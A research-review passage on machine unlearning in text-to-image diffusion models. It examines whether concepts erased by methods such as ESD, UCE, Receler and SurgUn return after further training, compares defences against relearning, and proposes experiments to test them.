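Further training strongly revived erased concepts in models unlearned with ESD and SalUn. After ESD removed "dog", training on pictures screened to contain no dogs brought the concept back completely. But UCE, MACE and Receler never reached the revival threshold for golf balls, and the UCE model's measured rate never rose above 10% for the dog or 2% for Pikachu. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* therefore overstates this work when it says that training on arbitrary concepts consistently revives the target for every method.

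"Arbitrary" is also too strong, because the training started with the most closely related concepts. (One passage in the supplementary material implies the opposite order, but the rest supports this one.) The ESD-u model had already trained on golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges and miniature golf when golf balls returned. The last three concepts, which were the least related to golf, raised the rate only from 53% to 54%, and for SalUn the rate fell. The model may already have recovered all it could by then, so starting with piano keyboards would better test whether training on unrelated pictures can bring golf balls back.

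A model that had never learned about golf balls might also learn something about them from this training. A picture of a tee, combined with what the model has learned about tennis balls, could be enough for it to produce a small white ball on a tee. The same applies to Van Gogh, whose list starts with "vivid and expressive landscape" and continues with Fauvism and Impressionism. George, Dasaraju and colleagues don't report the same training on a model that had never learned the target, so we can't tell how much of the concept's return came from knowledge that survived unlearning.

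### When the baseline is there

The missing comparison exists for image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made classifiers unlearn particular training pictures, such as a group of atypical aeroplanes, until accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. They then trained the classifiers further on only the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the "forgotten" pictures rose to nearly 100% with many different unlearning methods, while a classifier retrained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50%.

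This is much stronger evidence than a quick return alone. The further training contained none of the forgotten pictures, and the retrained classifier couldn't work out their labels from what remained, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept some information about them. Remembering a picture's label is a much smaller task than drawing a horse, though, so we can't infer from this result how much of a concept survives in a diffusion model.

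*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes another test, designed for language models. Researchers unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the others. The facts are independent, such as different people's birthdays, so retraining on some can't teach the model the rest. If the model then recalls the held-out facts, they were still in its weights. After retraining, no unlearning technique in the original experiments had come close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts.

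A later correction to the post changed the result for one of its four datasets. That dataset consisted of random names and birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning, and some names appeared with more than one birthday. After the researchers fixed this, they could no longer recover those facts, so unlearning seemed to have removed them. The results for the other three datasets, which covered facts from the model's original training, didn't change. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Researchers who teach a diffusion model an invented animal and then unlearn it could overestimate how well their method removes concepts learned in pretraining. An invented animal is safer as the new concept in a savings test.

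The held-out design could work for painters too. Researchers could unlearn Van Gogh, retrain the model on half of his famous paintings with their titles, and then prompt it for the other half by title. The sunflowers might teach a naive model something about his brushwork but not the layout of *The Starry Night*, so if the retrained model reproduced that layout, it must have kept it through unlearning.

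### Why some edits come undone

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post about language models, suggests that relearning is fast because the structure behind an ability remains in the weights after unlearning, so training only has to reconnect it to the right inputs rather than rebuild it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) supports a similar view. Many of the unlearned models it examines appear to succeed mainly because the last layer's features no longer line up with the classifier, and a little training could presumably realign them.

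If so, UCE's results are puzzling. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a learned embedding brought targets back in 71.2% of the UCE model's pictures, so the model could evidently still draw them easily. Yet training on other concepts barely revived the golf ball, the dog or Pikachu.

The way a layer learns may explain this. UCE changes the matrices that turn text into keys and values. When such a matrix $W$ trains on a text vector $\tau$, the gradient is $\delta\tau^\top$, where $\delta$ depends on the error. One step with learning rate $\lambda$ then changes the layer's output for the target's text vector $\tau_u$ by

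$$-\lambda\,\delta\,(\tau\cdot\tau_u)$$

If the two text vectors are at right angles, this is zero. Training on "yoga mat" would then leave UCE's edit to "golf ball" almost untouched, while training on "golf club" would disturb it more because the two phrases share a word. This argument covers only one layer, and training changes the rest of the network too. But it shows how an edit that removes nothing from the rest of the network can survive unrelated training, since the phrase "golf ball" stays disconnected if nobody trains on it.

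An unlearned concept that doesn't return during unrelated training may still be intact in the model. Training on the concept itself is the better test of whether it has been removed, provided the results can be compared with those of a model that never learned it.

Training data that seems unrelated to the forgotten concept can also help bring it back. In one language-model experiment, researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter book, and training it on general descriptions of the characters brought back parts of the passage. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of such failures, so the form of the training sentences may matter as well as their topic. For image models, the equivalent might be pictures with a similar composition, such as a lawn with a small object in the middle.

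### Defences against relearning

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) prepares for further training by simulating it. Each round of unlearning works roughly as follows.

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Train the copy for $M$ steps on data that someone might use to restore the target.
3. Score the copy with a second objective, which depends on both the restoration data and the retained data.
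4. Work out how a small change to the original weights would have changed that score, and include this in the next update.

With $\theta$ for the current weights and $\theta^{FT}$ for the copy after its simulated training, the last step is

$$g \leftarrow g + \gamma_2\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{meta}(\theta^{FT}; D_{FT}, D_{retain}),\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \omega\, g$$

The vector $g$ collects the gradients for the round, $\gamma_2$ sets the weight of the second objective, and $\omega$ is the learning rate. The objective trains the model to lose related concepts as it relearns the target. For example, retraining the model on horses would cause it to lose donkeys and saddles, which should make horses harder to relearn and the model less useful.

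The defence can work even if the unlearned model still contains everything it knew about horses, as long as relearning them damages other concepts. Savings alone could therefore be misleading. If horses returned in 50 steps but donkeys disappeared during relearning, savings would be high even though the defence had worked as intended. A relearning test should record NP along with the target's return.

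The defence also depends on how well the simulation matches the training people do in practice. Someone who trains on different pictures, or for far longer than $M$ steps, may avoid the damage. The damage may also affect people with no interest in horses, for example if they train the model to draw better zebras.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* is a more recent defence against the revival that George, Dasaraju and colleagues found. Gradient projection removes the part of a weight update that lies along certain directions. This could help because, in the formula for a single layer, training on retained concepts changes the layer only along the directions those concepts use, so an edit confined to other directions should survive that training.

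Such an edit would offer little protection against training on the target itself, because pictures of horses use the directions the edit lies in. If donkeys use most of the same directions as horses, a strict projection leaves few directions for removing the horse concept. Loosening the projection would allow a stronger edit, but training on donkeys could then undo part of that edit.

Siddiqui and colleagues propose regularising the weights directly. If unlearning barely changes the weights, further training may need to change them only slightly to undo it, so it makes sense to control the model's final weights as well as its outputs.

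Distillation goes further by training a new network to copy the unlearned model's outputs, in the hope of doing so without copying any hidden structure in the old weights. For a diffusion model, this would mean training a new U-Net on the unlearned model's predictions for a wide range of prompts. The new U-Net might still learn traces of the horse concept from prompts about jockeys and racetracks, and training it would take far more compute than a local edit.

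### Does resistance cost other concepts?

A method could resist relearning simply because it did more damage. Nobody has tested this directly, but two sets of published results allow a rough comparison. The first two columns of the table come from George, Dasaraju and colleagues, and the last two from Ranjan and colleagues' cat test. The last column averages lynx, tiger and panther.

| Method | Golf balls after further training | Dogs after further training | Cats left after unlearning "cat" | Similar animals still drawn |
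|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54% | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| MACE | 15% | 49% | 7% | 67% |
| UCE | 11% | 5% | 47% | 76% |
| Receler | 4% | 22% | 5% | 18% |

Receler fits the idea that resistance comes from damage. It does best on the golf ball and second best on the dog, but it destroys most of the model's ability to draw similar animals. After it removes "gas pump", related objects such as vending machines and cash machines are recognisable in only 9% of pictures.

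ESD and MACE don't fit this pattern, because they keep about the same share of similar animals, yet the golf ball and the dog return far more often after ESD. UCE combines strong resistance with the highest retention, but it left almost half of the cats in the second test. It had removed dogs completely in the first test, so the two tests probably used edits of different strength.

Receler's resistance may also come from its design, which adds small adapters to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. If later training doesn't change the adapters, they can keep blocking the target concept while the original weights change. The resistance would disappear if someone removed the adapters.

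A proper test would measure NP, CP and savings on the same unlearned models. For meta-unlearning, it would also have to measure NP again after harmless training, because the damage is supposed to appear only then.

### What is known about SurgUn

Ranjan and colleagues do not report training a SurgUn model further, on either the target concept or harmless pictures, to see whether the target returns. They cite *The Illusion of Unlearning*, which is about further training, but as evidence that earlier methods are vulnerable to paraphrased and adversarial prompts.

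The closest experiment to a relearning test is the sequential removal of six styles. The appendix reports each style's UA after every removal. With SurgUn, UA stays at or near 100% for all six, so five more rounds of training did not bring back the first style, Abstractionism. Retention falls from 85% to 63% over the sequence, which is much less steady than the main text suggests. It is still far better than ESD's final retention of 12%.

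This shows that later SurgUn edits don't undo earlier ones. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because every round pushes the model away from another style and uses distractors again. If competition suppresses Abstractionism, the later rounds may even strengthen that suppression. The drop in retention could also make any style harder to recover.

SurgUn changes only one attention block, so most of what the model knew about the target should still be in place, which is a reason to expect high savings. But the loss that suppresses the name also trains that block to do badly on pictures of the target, which might slow relearning if only that block could change. A good test would therefore merge the adapter into the model, then retrain once with all the weights trainable and once with only the edited block trainable.

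Measuring savings would also test the claim by Ranjan and colleagues that SurgUn's varied replacement pictures leave no stable route back to the target. If they are right, SurgUn should have lower savings than ESD when both start from the same UA.

### A direct test of competition

If competition causes forgetting, the old association still exists but stronger ones outcompete it. A prompt or a learned embedding changes the cue but not the strength of the competing associations. Further training can change that strength, so it tests the theory more directly than any probe does. People can recover old responses when newer ones fade, and a model should do the same if the theory applies to it.

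High savings wouldn't be enough to establish this. They would show that the target survived, but a target could also survive gradient ascent that had only disrupted the way to it. The test has to weaken the competitors without teaching the model anything about the target. For "bird", it could go like this:

1. Unlearn "bird" with SurgUn in one model. In a second model, use only the push away from birds, with no distractors, until UA is the same.
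2. Train both models to stop connecting the prompt "bird" with candles, cheese and the other distractors. Use no pictures of birds.
3. Count how often birds return in each model, and check that both still draw retained concepts.

If birds returned in the first model but not the second, the distractors must have been suppressing them. If they returned equally often in both, this kind of training would revive birds however they had been suppressed. If they returned in neither, competition would look less likely as the main cause, although the push away from birds could also have destroyed the association.

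An unlearning run with SurgUn takes about 25 minutes on one graphics card, so the whole comparison for a single target should take a few hours.
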